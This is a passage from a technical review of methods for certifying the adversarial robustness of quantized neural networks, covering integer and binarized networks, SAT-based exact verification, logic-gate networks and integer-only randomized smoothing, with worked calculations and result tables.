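Xu and Singh certified the seven-layer networks with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier for networks with real-number arithmetic. It bounds neurons with sloping lines and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Xu and Singh do not say in what form they gave it the int8 network, and the meaning of the certificates depends on that form.

Their appendix describes post-training quantization as a function that rounds a weight to the grid and converts it back to a real number. If they rounded only the weights, the result is an ordinary floating-point network whose weights lie on a coarse grid, and the verifier can handle it directly. But the proof then leaves out the rounding and saturation of activations, which cause most of the difficulty of integer networks.

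The CACTUS certificates most likely apply to a network with 8-bit weights and real-valued activations, rather than the integer network that a device would run. Verifying rounded activations with α,β-CROWN would have required bounds for staircase functions, and the paper describes none. The theorem also covers only weights. The same doubt applies to the certified accuracy of the reproduced QA-IBP network.

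The appendix doesn't settle the matter because its formulas for the scale and the zero-point are inconsistent with each other. For weights between −0.5 and 0.5 and integers from −128 to 127, they would turn every positive weight into about −0.002, so the actual program must have used a different conversion.

One could resolve the question by running the published weights as a true integer network and verifying that network with the bounds of Lechner and colleagues, or with an integer programming tool on a sample of images. Until someone does, the 58.33% at 2/255 is good evidence that training can prepare a network for rounded weights, but only weak evidence about integer arithmetic.

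### One bound for every rounding

Dang, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks*, include rounding in the proof. They bound how far a network's outputs can move, over a finite set of data, under any quantization of its inputs, weights and activations up to a given coarseness, which they call the maximum quantization diameter. The bound covers a continuous family of number formats and rounding rules, so changing the format within that family requires no new proof.

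The hard part is that weights and activations now vary at the same time. If rounding moves a weight w by a and an activation x by b, their product becomes

(w + a)(x + b) = wx + wb + xa + ab

In ordinary IBP the weights are fixed, so only the term wb appears and each layer stays linear. The term ab multiplies two unknowns. The expression is linear in each when the other is fixed, which makes the problem bilinear. Dang and colleagues formulate it as an optimization problem and derive provable bounds from it.

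Such a formulation can track dependencies, unlike interval arithmetic, so when a rounding error reaches a later neuron by two routes, its contributions can cancel.

But solving an optimization problem is slow, so Dang and colleagues train with a faster scheme based on interval bound propagation (IBP). Unlike ordinary IBP, the scheme multiplies two intervals. If w = 0.5 and x = 2, and rounding can move each by up to 0.1, the product lies between 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76 and 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26. A network trained on such bounds learns to keep its answers stable for every rounding within the limit.

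They tested several architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and report non-trivial bounds on guaranteed accuracy and a significant improvement from the robust training.

This guarantee differs from adversarial robustness. In the problem that Dang and colleagues pose, quantization changes the inputs, and a rounding step is usually much smaller than the change an attacker may make. In principle, the interval scheme could cover both, because the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the change. The starting box would include the attacker's radius as well as the rounding error.

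The obstacle is the width of the bounds, because the unknown rounding of one layer's weights can widen them more than the attack does. Suppose a neuron has 576 inputs that average 0.5, and rounding can move each weight by up to 1/128, as on the 1/64 grid that QA-IBP uses. In the worst case, all the errors shift the sum in the same direction, for a total of 576 × 0.5/128 = 2.25. In the rough calculation for the QA-IBP network, an attack of 4/255 gave a radius of 1.7 after a layer of this size.

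Real rounding errors mostly cancel. If they are independent and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical shift is about 0.06, nearly forty times smaller than the worst case. QA-IBP computes its bounds from the exact rounded weights, so the weights add no width. A guarantee for every rounding has to cover grids whose errors add up instead of cancelling, although a developer will use only a few grids and could check each one.

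### When overflow wraps around

Number formats also differ in how they treat values that are too large. QA-IBP assumes that these values saturate, but on some hardware they wrap around. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 127 then gives −128. Wrapping doesn't preserve order, and the validity proof for QA-IBP depends on order. If a neuron's value before overflow lies between 120 and 130, wrapping turns these bounds into 120 and −126, so the computed lower bound is above the upper one. A certificate for saturating arithmetic is therefore invalid on a device that wraps, unless it also shows that no value overflows.

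*Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) trains networks for fixed-point hardware. It uses a Lyapunov function from control theory, a measure of a system's energy that must not grow if the system is to remain stable. Here, the energy is the average squared activation in a layer. Whenever it exceeds the previous layer's energy or a fixed limit, the network scales down all the layer's activations until it exceeds neither.

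They tested this on a small transformer that treats each image as 16 patches, trained on 10,000 MNIST images. In 32-bit floating point, it classified 89.15% of test images correctly. Quantization-aware training with 8-bit wrapping arithmetic failed: accuracy was 10.88%, and 13.9% of activations overflowed. With the energy limit, accuracy was 85.80%, and only 0.008% of activations overflowed.

The method guarantees that the energy stays within its limit, which is much weaker than guaranteeing no overflow. A layer's state has 16 × 64 = 1,024 values, and the highest energy in the 8-bit test was about 0.39. Because the energy is an average over these values, a single value could still reach 20, while the activation format ends just below 4. The scaling also comes after the wrapping, so it shrinks a corrupted value without restoring its sign. If the 0.008% overflow rate refers to the states of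 the four layers, there is about one overflow for every three images.

Hamadouche and Hussain do not consider adversarial inputs or prove anything about the predicted class. Interval bounds could provide the missing guarantee that no allowed input causes an overflow. This guarantee holds if the upper and lower bounds of every value stay inside the format's range, and wrapping and saturating hardware then compute the same result.

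## Do one-bit networks make exact proofs easier?

Eight-bit networks are hard for exact solvers because the solvers have to model rounding and saturation at every neuron. A binarized neural network avoids most of this work because its weights are +1 or −1 and its activations are 0 or 1, so computing each neuron's output takes little more than counting.

### A neuron as a counting rule

A binarized neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies batch normalization and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero. After training, batch normalization just multiplies the sum by one constant and adds another. Suppose a neuron has weights 1, −1 and 1, and these constants are 0.5 and −0.35. It outputs 1 if

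0.5(x₁ − x₂ + x₃) − 0.35 ≥ 0, or x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.7

The left side of the second inequality is a whole number, so 0.7 can become 1 without changing the result. Since −x₂ equals (1 − x₂) − 1, and 1 − x₂ is "not x₂", the rule becomes

x₁ + (not x₂) + x₃ ≥ 2

The neuron therefore outputs 1 if at least two of these three conditions hold: x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0, and x₃ is 1. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this constraint as an example.

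A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which is an "or" of variables and negated variables. Six clauses describe the example neuron. Three require that if the output is 1, at least one condition in every pair holds. The other three require the output to be 1 whenever both conditions in any pair hold.

To test robustness, one adds clauses that restrict the pixels to allowed values and require a wrong class to win, so every solution is an attack.

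Larger neurons need a more compact translation. Writing out "at least 50 of 100 conditions hold" directly takes about 10^29 clauses. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) instead adds helper variables that keep a running count, each recording whether a statement such as "at least 3 of the first 7 conditions hold" is true. The same neuron needs about 5,000 of them.

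Their formulas were still large, averaging 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses for networks with only 500 hidden neurons. Within 300 seconds per image, the solver settled 180 of 200 MNIST images at a radius of one pixel step. The networks had no robustness training. On a version of MNIST with photographic backgrounds, the solver proved 138 of 200 images robust at one pixel step, 20 at three and 3 at five.

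### Training for the solver

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed the training so that the resulting formulas would be easy to solve. They wanted many weights to be zero, which removes conditions from the count, and the counting thresholds to be low.

An existing method sets a weight to zero when its underlying floating-point value is small. In a small convolutional network, this removed 84% of the weights in the largest fully connected layer but only 16% and 40% in the two convolutional layers. Jia and Rinard's method, BinMask, gives every weight a second trainable number that switches it on or off. Weight decay pushes these numbers towards zero, so the less useful weights are gradually switched off. BinMask removed at least 83% of the weights in every layer. On 40 MNIST images at a radius of 0.1, the mean solving time fell from 756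 seconds to 0.002, while standard accuracy fell only from 97.59% to 97.35%.

Sparsity was not enough for a larger network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. With robustness training at a radius of 0.3, the solver still timed out after an hour on 65% of the images. Jia and Rinard wrote each neuron's rule in the form "at most b conditions hold" and added a penalty to the loss:

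η · max(b − 5, 0)

η sets the strength of the penalty. A low b helps because the solver can determine the neuron's output as soon as b + 1 conditions hold. The penalty reduced the average b from 148.3 to 2.7 and the mean solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Standard accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%.

They also extended the solver MiniSat. Their version, MiniSatCS, stores each counting rule as a single constraint and tracks how many of its conditions are known to hold or fail. In the example neuron, if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the solver infers that the output is 1 without knowing x₃. If the output is 1 and x₂ is 1, it infers that x₁ and x₃ are both 1.

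Training contributed more to verification speed than the new solver, MiniSatCS. On the larger MNIST network with both training changes, unmodified MiniSat took 0.242 seconds per image. Without the threshold penalty, even MiniSatCS usually timed out.

### Training for robustness

Jia and Rinard trained on attacked images rather than interval bounds. This is difficult with one-bit activations because the attack relies on gradients, and the step from 0 to 1 has no gradient. The usual straight-through estimator for binarized networks passes the gradient through unchanged if the value before the step is between −1 and 1, and blocks it otherwise.

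With this estimator, a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 seemed to withstand the attack on 22.79% of test images, but the solver proved it robust on only 11.13%. Jia and Rinard replaced the sharp cutoff with a smooth one and adjusted its width before each pass through the data so that the attack succeeded as often as possible, which raised certified accuracy to 20.08%. In the last ten passes, they also trained on counterexamples the solver had found where the attack failed, and certified accuracy rose to 22.55%.

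The next table compares their networks with floating-point networks of the same two architectures, which Xiao and colleagues trained in 2019 to suit an exact verifier. Each pair gives standard and certified accuracy in percent. The times are means per image and include building the formula.

| Dataset, radius and size | One-bit | Time | Floating-point | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
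| MNIST, 0.1, small | 97.44 / 89.29 | 0.016 s | 98.68 / 94.33 | 0.05% | 5.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.1, large | 97.46 / 91.68 | 0.11 s | 98.95 / 95.6 | 0% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3, small | 94.31 / 66.42 | 0.015 s | 97.33 / 80.68 | 1.02% | 7.1 s |
| MNIST, 0.3, large | 96.36 / 77.59 | 0.12 s | 97.54 / 59.6 | 24.1% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, small | 46.58 / 26.13 | 0.027 s | 61.12 / 45.93 | 1.86% | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, large | 47.35 / 30.49 | 0.18 s | 61.41 / 41.4 | 9.6% | 366 s |
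| CIFAR-10, 8/255, small | 37.75 / 18.93 | 0.033 s | 40.45 / 20.27 | 2.47% | 61 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, large | 35.00 / 22.55 | 0.18 s | 42.81 / 19.8 | 5.4% | 422 s |

The solver settled every image for the one-bit networks. Even with the slowest of them, it could check all 10,000 test images one after another in about half an hour. Jia and Rinard copied the times for the floating-point networks from the earlier publication, so the hardware probably differed, but different hardware can't explain a speed difference of several hundred times.

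The paper describes the certified accuracy as comparable in most cases. That is too favorable for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the one-bit networks are 11 to 20 points behind the floating-point networks. The large one-bit network is ahead at the larger radius on both datasets, but the floating-point network could be ahead on both if enough of its undecided images proved robust.

The one-bit results also look weak beside those of newer methods. At 2/255, the best floating-point network in Mao and colleagues' comparison and Xu and Singh's 8-bit reproduction of QA-IBP both have at least 26 percentage points more certified accuracy. At 8/255, the best floating-point network is about 13 points ahead, but the QA-IBP reproduction is slightly behind the one-bit network of 2020, even though the reproduction's certificates may not cover rounded activations.

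A better verifier can't improve the one-bit figures, because the solver has found an actual attack on every correctly classified image that has no certificate. The remaining loss must come from the network and its training.

One-bit arithmetic seems to be only part of the cause. With ordinary training and BinMask, the large network reached 67.46% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding the threshold penalty lowered this to 63.18%. With robustness training at 8/255, the penalty lowered standard accuracy much more, from 53.91% to 35.17%, but raised accuracy under attack from 15.32% to 24.69%.

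For a developer who needs a good image classifier, the loss of accuracy probably outweighs the fast proofs. One-bit networks are more attractive when the task is easy or the property is complicated. For example, Jia and Rinard combined two MNIST networks and rejected any image that the two classified differently. An attack then succeeds only if both networks output the same wrong class. The solver took 0.003 seconds per image and found that attacks at a radius of 0.3 succeeded on 17.21% of images, compared with 22.41% for the better network alone. The pair had 93.32% standard accuracy.

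### Are the first and last layers discrete?

Binarized networks usually take floating-point or fixed-point inputs in the first layer, which makes the SAT formula much more complicated. Narodytska and colleagues reduced each pixel to one bit, which lowered accuracy by less than one point. Jia and Rinard kept a few levels by rounding each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step. A pixel that can be at level 3, 4 or 5 becomes 3 + t₁ + t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are each 0 or 1, so the first layer also reduces to counting.

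Their steps are very coarse, at 0.61 of the pixel range on MNIST and about 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They chose steps slightly wider than twice the largest radius, so an attack can move a pixel between at most two levels. On MNIST, an attack with radius 0.3 can't change the black background, because it can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which is less than half a step and rounds back to zero. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so input rounding stops much of the attack before the first neuron. The proof remains valid if the device rounds the same way. But a floating-point network could also round its inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one-bit arithmetic.

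The integer thresholds already account for normalization in the hidden layers, as when 0.7 became 1 in the example. The device should store those integers, because if it computes the normalization in floating point instead, a tiny error could change the output of a neuron whose unrounded threshold is very close to a whole number.

The last layer keeps real-valued scores because one-bit scores would often tie. Jia and Rinard use the same normalization factor for every class, so when the solver compares two classes, it can divide out the factor and compare a difference of whole-number counts with a constant threshold. This restriction didn't reduce accuracy in their test, where a small CIFAR-10 network reached 55.22% with a shared factor and 54.74% with separate ones. An integer-only device can make the same comparison, so no part of the network has to run in floating point.

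### Can one trust the solver?

An exact proof still depends on a correct solver, and a report that no attack exists is harder to check than an attack. SAT solvers normally write a proof that a separate program can verify, but the standard proof format doesn't support counting constraints, so MiniSatCS, which uses them, can't produce such a proof.

Yang and colleagues extended the format and built a new solver, along with a proof checker that they formally verified down to its machine code. For the example neuron, one proof step might be that if the output is 0, x₁ and x₃ cannot both be 1. The checker confirms this by counting the conditions again.

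They tested the tools on 125 queries for which no attack exists. Their solver answered each query within 500 seconds, and the checker confirmed 124 of the answers. A competing solver answered 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 in time. Proof checking also exposed a bug in their solver, which had made incorrect inferences after reversing some conditions. But the checker starts from the formula, so it could still miss an error in translating the network into that formula.

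The 125 queries came from a benchmark of 960. The networks could be attacked in the other 835, so Yang and colleagues also estimated how many adversarial inputs there are within a given number of flipped input bits. Their method adds random constraints that each rule out about half of the remaining adversarial inputs. If 20 remain after 30 constraints, the estimate is 20 × 2^30, or about 21 billion. The estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The tools produced certified counts for 86% of the queries, compared with 4% for the earlier approach.

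Some restricted attacks are much simpler to check. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies attacks that cover part of an image with a single colour. The network's output stays constant within ranges of that colour's values, which allows a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Truth tables and logic gates

Low thresholds and sparse weights make a neuron easy to verify because its output depends on few conditions. Some newer architectures build in this restriction.

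Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi (2022), in *Truth-Table Net*, proposed a convolutional network whose filters each read only a few binary inputs. A filter may use real-valued arithmetic internally, but one can run it on every possible input and record the results. With nine inputs, for example, this takes 512 runs. As *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (2023) explains, the resulting table gives an exact Boolean formula for the filter. A device that uses the table doesn't need the filter's real-valued arithmetic. Benamira and colleagues report high verified accuracy, fast verification and no timeouts. An end-to-end proof also has to cover the network's separate pre-processing and final layers.

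Each neuron in a logic-gate network takes only two inputs. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to choose one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, such as AND or XOR, for each neuron. During training, a neuron outputs a weighted average of all 16, using smooth versions such as a × b for AND. Afterwards, it keeps only the function with the largest weight. The finished network can classify over a million MNIST images per second on one processor core.

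This last step changes the function, just as rounding does, so a proof about the averaged network would not apply to the finished circuit. But the circuit is easy to verify directly because each gate needs at most four clauses. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) points out that the inputs must also be binary. The class scores are also discrete because they are counts of output bits.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used such circuits in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* to prove a stronger kind of robustness, which covers all possible inputs instead of small regions around test images. This property requires that if the network is sufficiently confident about one input, it gives the same answer for every similar input. They also tested fairness by requiring the answer to stay the same when only a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, changes.

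The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified tabular data with 7 to 16 features. In the fairness tests for gender and ethnicity, the solver handled every network on four of the five datasets, finding the lowest confidence at which the guarantee holds. On the fifth, a set of credit records, it exceeded the eight-hour limit for networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Small gates therefore don't ensure short solving times, especially when the proof has to compare every pair of similar inputs.

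Kresse and colleagues trained their networks for accuracy, not robustness, and did not test them on images. Other researchers are working on larger logic-gate networks. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) arranges gates in trees that act as image filters, and *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) looks for better ways to add more of these filters. Jia and Rinard's results suggest that such networks would also need robustness training, since an exact solver can certify only images on which the network is robust.

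## Can random smoothing certify an integer-only network?

Interval bounds and exact solvers must track a perturbation through every neuron, so they don't scale to large networks. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and counts how often each answer occurs. It doesn't use any information about the network's internals, so rounding and saturation cause no special trouble. The obstacle on an integer-only chip is that the noise is normally floating-point.

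### From votes to a radius

Smoothing turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to output after random noise changes x. The noise is usually Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each value in x.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker has to move x to change g's answer. If f gives the winning class to noisy copies of x with probability p, and p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change δ with

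‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 90%, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an attack of that size could change one value by 0.64, or 100 values by 0.064 each, which is about 16 steps on the original 0 to 255 scale.

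The proof uses the most fragile base classifier that fits the votes, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. If 90% of the noisy copies of x fall on the correct side, this boundary is 1.28σ away from x. Moving x towards it by less than that leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side, so the majority vote does not change.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class, then classify another 100,000 to get a lower confidence limit, which they use in place of p. If 90,000 of those copies are assigned the guessed class, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks to 0.63. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies are assigned the guessed class, the radius is only about 3.8σ.

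Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 with a floating-point ResNet-50. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and no other certified method had worked on it at full resolution.

### Noise on an integer grid

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, designed a version called IntRS that needs no floating-point arithmetic on the device. Drawing Gaussian noise requires floating-point operations, which some chips lack. A developer could store rounded noise in advance, but Lin and colleagues argue that the rounding error would then be hard to account for in a proof. They use a discrete Gaussian distribution instead, whose values lie on the integer grid from the start:

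P(noise = k) is proportional to exp(−k² / 2σ²)

If σ is one grid step, the noise is 0 with probability 39.9%, +1 or −1 with probability 24.2% each, and +2 or −2 with probability 5.4% each. The device adds this noise to the pixels, runs the integer network and counts the predictions for each class. It then looks up the radius in a precomputed table and reports its square, which avoids taking a root.

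Lin and colleagues train the base classifier with ordinary quantization-aware training on noisy images, without computing bounds. They use the same σ as in certification so that the classifier learns to recognize images despite the noise. Sampling discrete noise for one batch of small images took more than three minutes, so they sampled it beforehand and shuffled it during training.

### The radius formula is only approximate

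The theorem behind IntRS keeps the formula of Cohen and colleagues but replaces Φ⁻¹ with the inverse CDF of the discrete distribution. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not verify its proof. The discrete inverse changes in jumps, so when σ is one grid step, vote shares of 75% and 90% both map to 1. One part of the proof would then give the same set of inputs two different probabilities, 75% and 90%.

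A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let σ be one grid step, and let the base classifier return A whenever the sum of eight inputs is at most 7 steps above its original value. This happens 99.6% of the time under the noise, so the discrete formula gives a radius of 3 steps. Raising all eight inputs by one step is a change of √8, or about 2.83 steps, which is within that radius, but A then gets only 43% of the votes. The ordinary Gaussian formula would have given a radius of 2.67 steps, which is slightly smaller than this change.

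The error is probably tiny in practice, but an approximate radius is still not a certificate. Lin and colleagues used σ between 0.12 and 1 times the pixel range. If their grid is as fine as the pixel values, σ is at least 30 steps, and the jumps change the radius by at most about one step, or 0.004 of the pixel range.

Voráček and Hein offer a cleaner solution using rounded Gaussian noise. The rounded noise needs no new proof, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, including one that begins by rounding its input. To draw the noise, Voráček and Hein's program picks a random whole number below 2^64 and compares it with a table of thresholds computed once in exact arithmetic. They tested this on floating-point networks, but the sampling needs only integer comparisons and additions, so it should also suit an integer-only chip.

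Smoothing in floating point can produce false certificates. Adding noise to a floating-point number leaves traces in its lowest bits, and a classifier can react to them. One classifier built to show this subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns 1 if it recovers exactly the same number. Ordinary smoothing certified class 1 within 1.26 of 210/255, although the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the input 0, which is 0.82 away. Integer addition is exact, so it leaves no such traces.

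The sound method changed certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most one percentage point. When all images shared the same noise, it took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82. Fresh noise for each image raised the time to 31.7 seconds. Shared noise is fine for certifying a fixed test set, but a deployed device that reused noise would have to keep it secret, because the guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses the input without knowing the noise.

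### Accuracy and speed

For CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues used ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, with 8-bit integers. The table shows certified accuracies for L2 changes to the input for IntRS, a floating-point network, and an integer network that receives ordinary Gaussian noise before its input is quantized.

| σ | L2 radius | Floating-point network | IntRS | Integer network, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
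| 0.25 | 0.25 | 62% | 61% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% | 39% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 15% | 12% | 5% |

Quantization lowers IntRS's accuracy by at most five points here. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small radii, as in floating point.

The large loss in the last column is harder to explain, but saturation at the input may be the cause. With σ = 1, nearly two thirds of noisy pixels fall outside the normal pixel range, so clipping them may have destroyed much of the image. Rounding the noise can't explain such a large loss, since Voráček and Hein rounded noisy images to whole pixel steps and lost almost nothing, though they allowed values far outside the normal range. If saturation is the cause, the advantage of IntRS in this comparison comes from the input format and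 not from the discrete distribution.

Lin and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs in 101 classes. With σ = 1, IntRS certified 56% of images at radius 0.5 and 52% at radius 2, compared with 51% and 41% for the floating-point network. They ran certification on only 100 images, so the apparent gain from quantization may be due to chance.

On a desktop processor, 100,000 votes on a CIFAR-10 image took 55.8 seconds with IntRS and 194.4 seconds in floating point. For Caltech-101, with 10,000 votes, the times were 29.5 and 159.9 seconds. IntRS was thus 3.5 and 5.4 times as fast, a slightly wider range than the "4× to 5×" in the paper. On an iPhone 11, the floating-point version took more than eight minutes for one CIFAR-10 image.

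A device that classifies images without computing a radius can use fewer votes. With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the integer network classified 73% of images correctly with 100 votes and abstained on 15%. With 1,000 votes, it classified 77% correctly and abstained on 5%. At the desktop speed above, 100 votes take about 0.06 seconds. That delay may be acceptable, but 100 votes require a hundred times the computation of an ordinary prediction, which is far more than 8-bit arithmetic saves. An interval certificate adds only about two passes through the network.

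### Choosing bit widths by certified radius

Using fewer bits reduces the computation needed for each vote, and some layers tolerate this better than others. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searches for how many bits to use for each layer's weights and activations. It measures computation as the product of the two bit widths, summed over every multiplication in the network, so a 4-bit network needs 16/1,024 of the computation of a 32-bit one, or about 1.6%.

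Other search methods maximize accuracy within a resource limit, while ARQ maximizes the average certified radius. These goals differ because of the shape of Φ⁻¹. Raising an image's vote share from 40% to 45% improves the base classifier's accuracy on noisy images but leaves the image uncertified. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.13σ to the radius, and going from 94% to 99% adds 0.77σ.

In each round, a reinforcement learning program proposes bit widths layer by layer. If the proposal exceeds the resource limit, ARQ lowers the widths, starting from the last layer. It then quantizes the network, trains it briefly on noisy images, and estimates the average radius from 500 validation images with 500 votes each. The reward is the change in average radius from the original network. ARQ reuses information from certifying the original network, which made the search 1.32 times as fast.

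The results below are for 500 test images per dataset. Each cell gives the average L2 radius and the standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier. The fixed-width networks use PACT and need about as much compute as ARQ.

| Network and σ | Floating-point | ARQ | Fixed width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 0.5, about 3 bits | 0.539 / 68.2% | 0.530 / 67.2% | 0.508 / 65.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 0.25, about 4 bits | 0.488 / 69.4% | 0.472 / 70.8% | 0.460 / 69.0% |
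| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 1.0, about 4 bits | 0.914 / 45.4% | 0.916 / 46.0% | 0.884 / 45.4% |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet, 0.25, about 4 bits | 0.457 / 67.0% | 0.385 / 62.0% | 0.376 / 60.2% |

The most surprising result is in the fixed-width column, where ResNet-50 keeps most of its certified radius at four bits even without a search. ARQ consistently improves on this, but by only 2% to 4% in these rows. MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, loses much more with or without the search. The ResNet-50 search took 72 hours on two GPUs, but it runs only once, and a 15-minute search on ResNet-20 still beat the other methods.

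Yang and colleagues estimated the time savings from a table of layer speeds for one accelerator and did not run the networks on it. At σ = 1, ARQ's MobileNetV2 reaches nearly the same radius as a 5-bit network, with an estimated time per batch of 17.1 milliseconds instead of 21.6.

The ARQ experiments also provide a check on IntRS. Lin and colleagues define certified accuracy as a share of the images on which the procedure did not abstain, which could inflate their results. But at the same σ, the floating-point ResNet-20 in the ARQ experiments has a certified accuracy within two percentage points of theirs at every radius both teams report. Either the procedure rarely abstained or Lin and colleagues used the normal definition after all.

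### Compared with an interval proof

L2 and L-infinity certificates cover different attacks. Changing one pixel value by 100/255 puts an image far outside an L-infinity radius of 8/255, but the L2 distance is only 0.39. Small changes to many values can add up to a large L2 distance. Changing all 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives an L2 distance of 0.22, while changing them by 2/255 gives 0.43 and by 8/255 gives 1.74.

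This conversion allows a rough comparison with QA-IBP. IntRS certifies 61% of CIFAR-10 at L2 radius 0.25, and so at least 61% at 1/255, where the original QA-IBP networks reached 34.1%. At larger perturbations, Xu and Singh's reproduction of QA-IBP appears to do better than IntRS. It has 56.90% certified accuracy at 2/255, where IntRS probably has a little under 50%, and 20.75% at 8/255, where IntRS has at most 12%.

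A better formula could not close this gap, because Cohen and colleagues proved that vote shares under Gaussian noise cannot certify anything outside the L2 ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how researchers have turned to other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes.

Smoothing has a clearer advantage on large images. Changing every pixel value in an ImageNet image by one step gives an L2 distance of 1.52, and Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of images at a larger radius of 2. Plain interval training certified 17.64% at one pixel step on TinyImageNet, which has smaller images and a fifth as many classes. Both results are for floating-point networks, but the ARQ results suggest that a 4-bit ResNet-50 would do about as well with smoothing.

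Random smoothing gives a weaker guarantee than deterministic certification. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so we should expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000 certified images. The certificate also applies only to the ideal smoothed classifier, which takes the majority vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. A single run of the integer network has no guarantee, and a device that takes a limited number of votes can abstain. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can force it to abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

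Random smoothing can certify the deployed arithmetic without a model of it. If the chip classifies the noisy inputs, the certificate covers whatever rounding and clipping the chip performs, as long as each prediction depends only on its own noisy input. ARQ's formulas convert quantized values back to real numbers, so its published radii probably describe a simulated integer network. A developer could obtain certificates for the real one by rerunning the predictions on the device.

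## Can one certify the floating-point network and bound what quantization changes?

A developer can also keep the training unchanged, certify the floating-point network with existing tools for real-number arithmetic, and then prove that quantization shifts the outputs too little to alter the predicted class. This works with any training method and any verifier. For each image, it requires a lower bound on the correct class's lead within the perturbation radius and an upper bound on how much quantization can change the scores there.

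### The 2δ rule

Let f be the floating-point network and g the integer network, with g's scores converted back to f's units. Suppose that for every input x′ within the radius

f_c(x′) − f_i(x′) ≥ m for every rival class i

|g_k(x′) − f_k(x′)| ≤ δ for every class k

Here c is the correct class and m is the certified margin. At worst, quantization lowers the correct class's score by δ and raises a rival's by δ, so

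g_c(x′) − g_i(x′) ≥ (f_c(x′) − δ) − (f_i(x′) + δ) ≥ m − 2δ

If m > 2δ, the correct class still wins and the certificate carries over.

In the earlier example, the correct class always scores at least 2.9 and its rival at most 2.6. With δ = 0.1, the correct class still scores at least 2.8 and its rival at most 2.7, so the correct class keeps its lead. With δ = 0.2, these bounds become 2.7 and 2.8, and the proof fails.

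The 2δ rule is sufficient but not necessary, because the two errors may never reach their worst values together. Bounding the change in the lead directly can give a tighter bound. For example, rounding down only the final scores always preserves a lead of one full step, but the 2δ rule requires a lead of two steps.

### When is δ small enough?

A rough calculation for one layer shows how the problem arises. Suppose a neuron has 576 inputs that average 0.5, its weights have an average magnitude of 0.05 and are quantized to multiples of 1/64, and the device rounds activations to the nearest multiple of 1/16.

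As in the earlier calculation for a layer of this size, rounding the weights typically shifts the neuron's sum by about 0.06. The developer knows the rounded weights, so a proof can use the actual errors. Rounding the activations is harder to bound because they change with the input. Each activation can move by up to 1/32, so the worst-case shift in the sum is 576 × 0.05 × 1/32 = 0.9. If the errors are independent, the typical shift is about 0.02.

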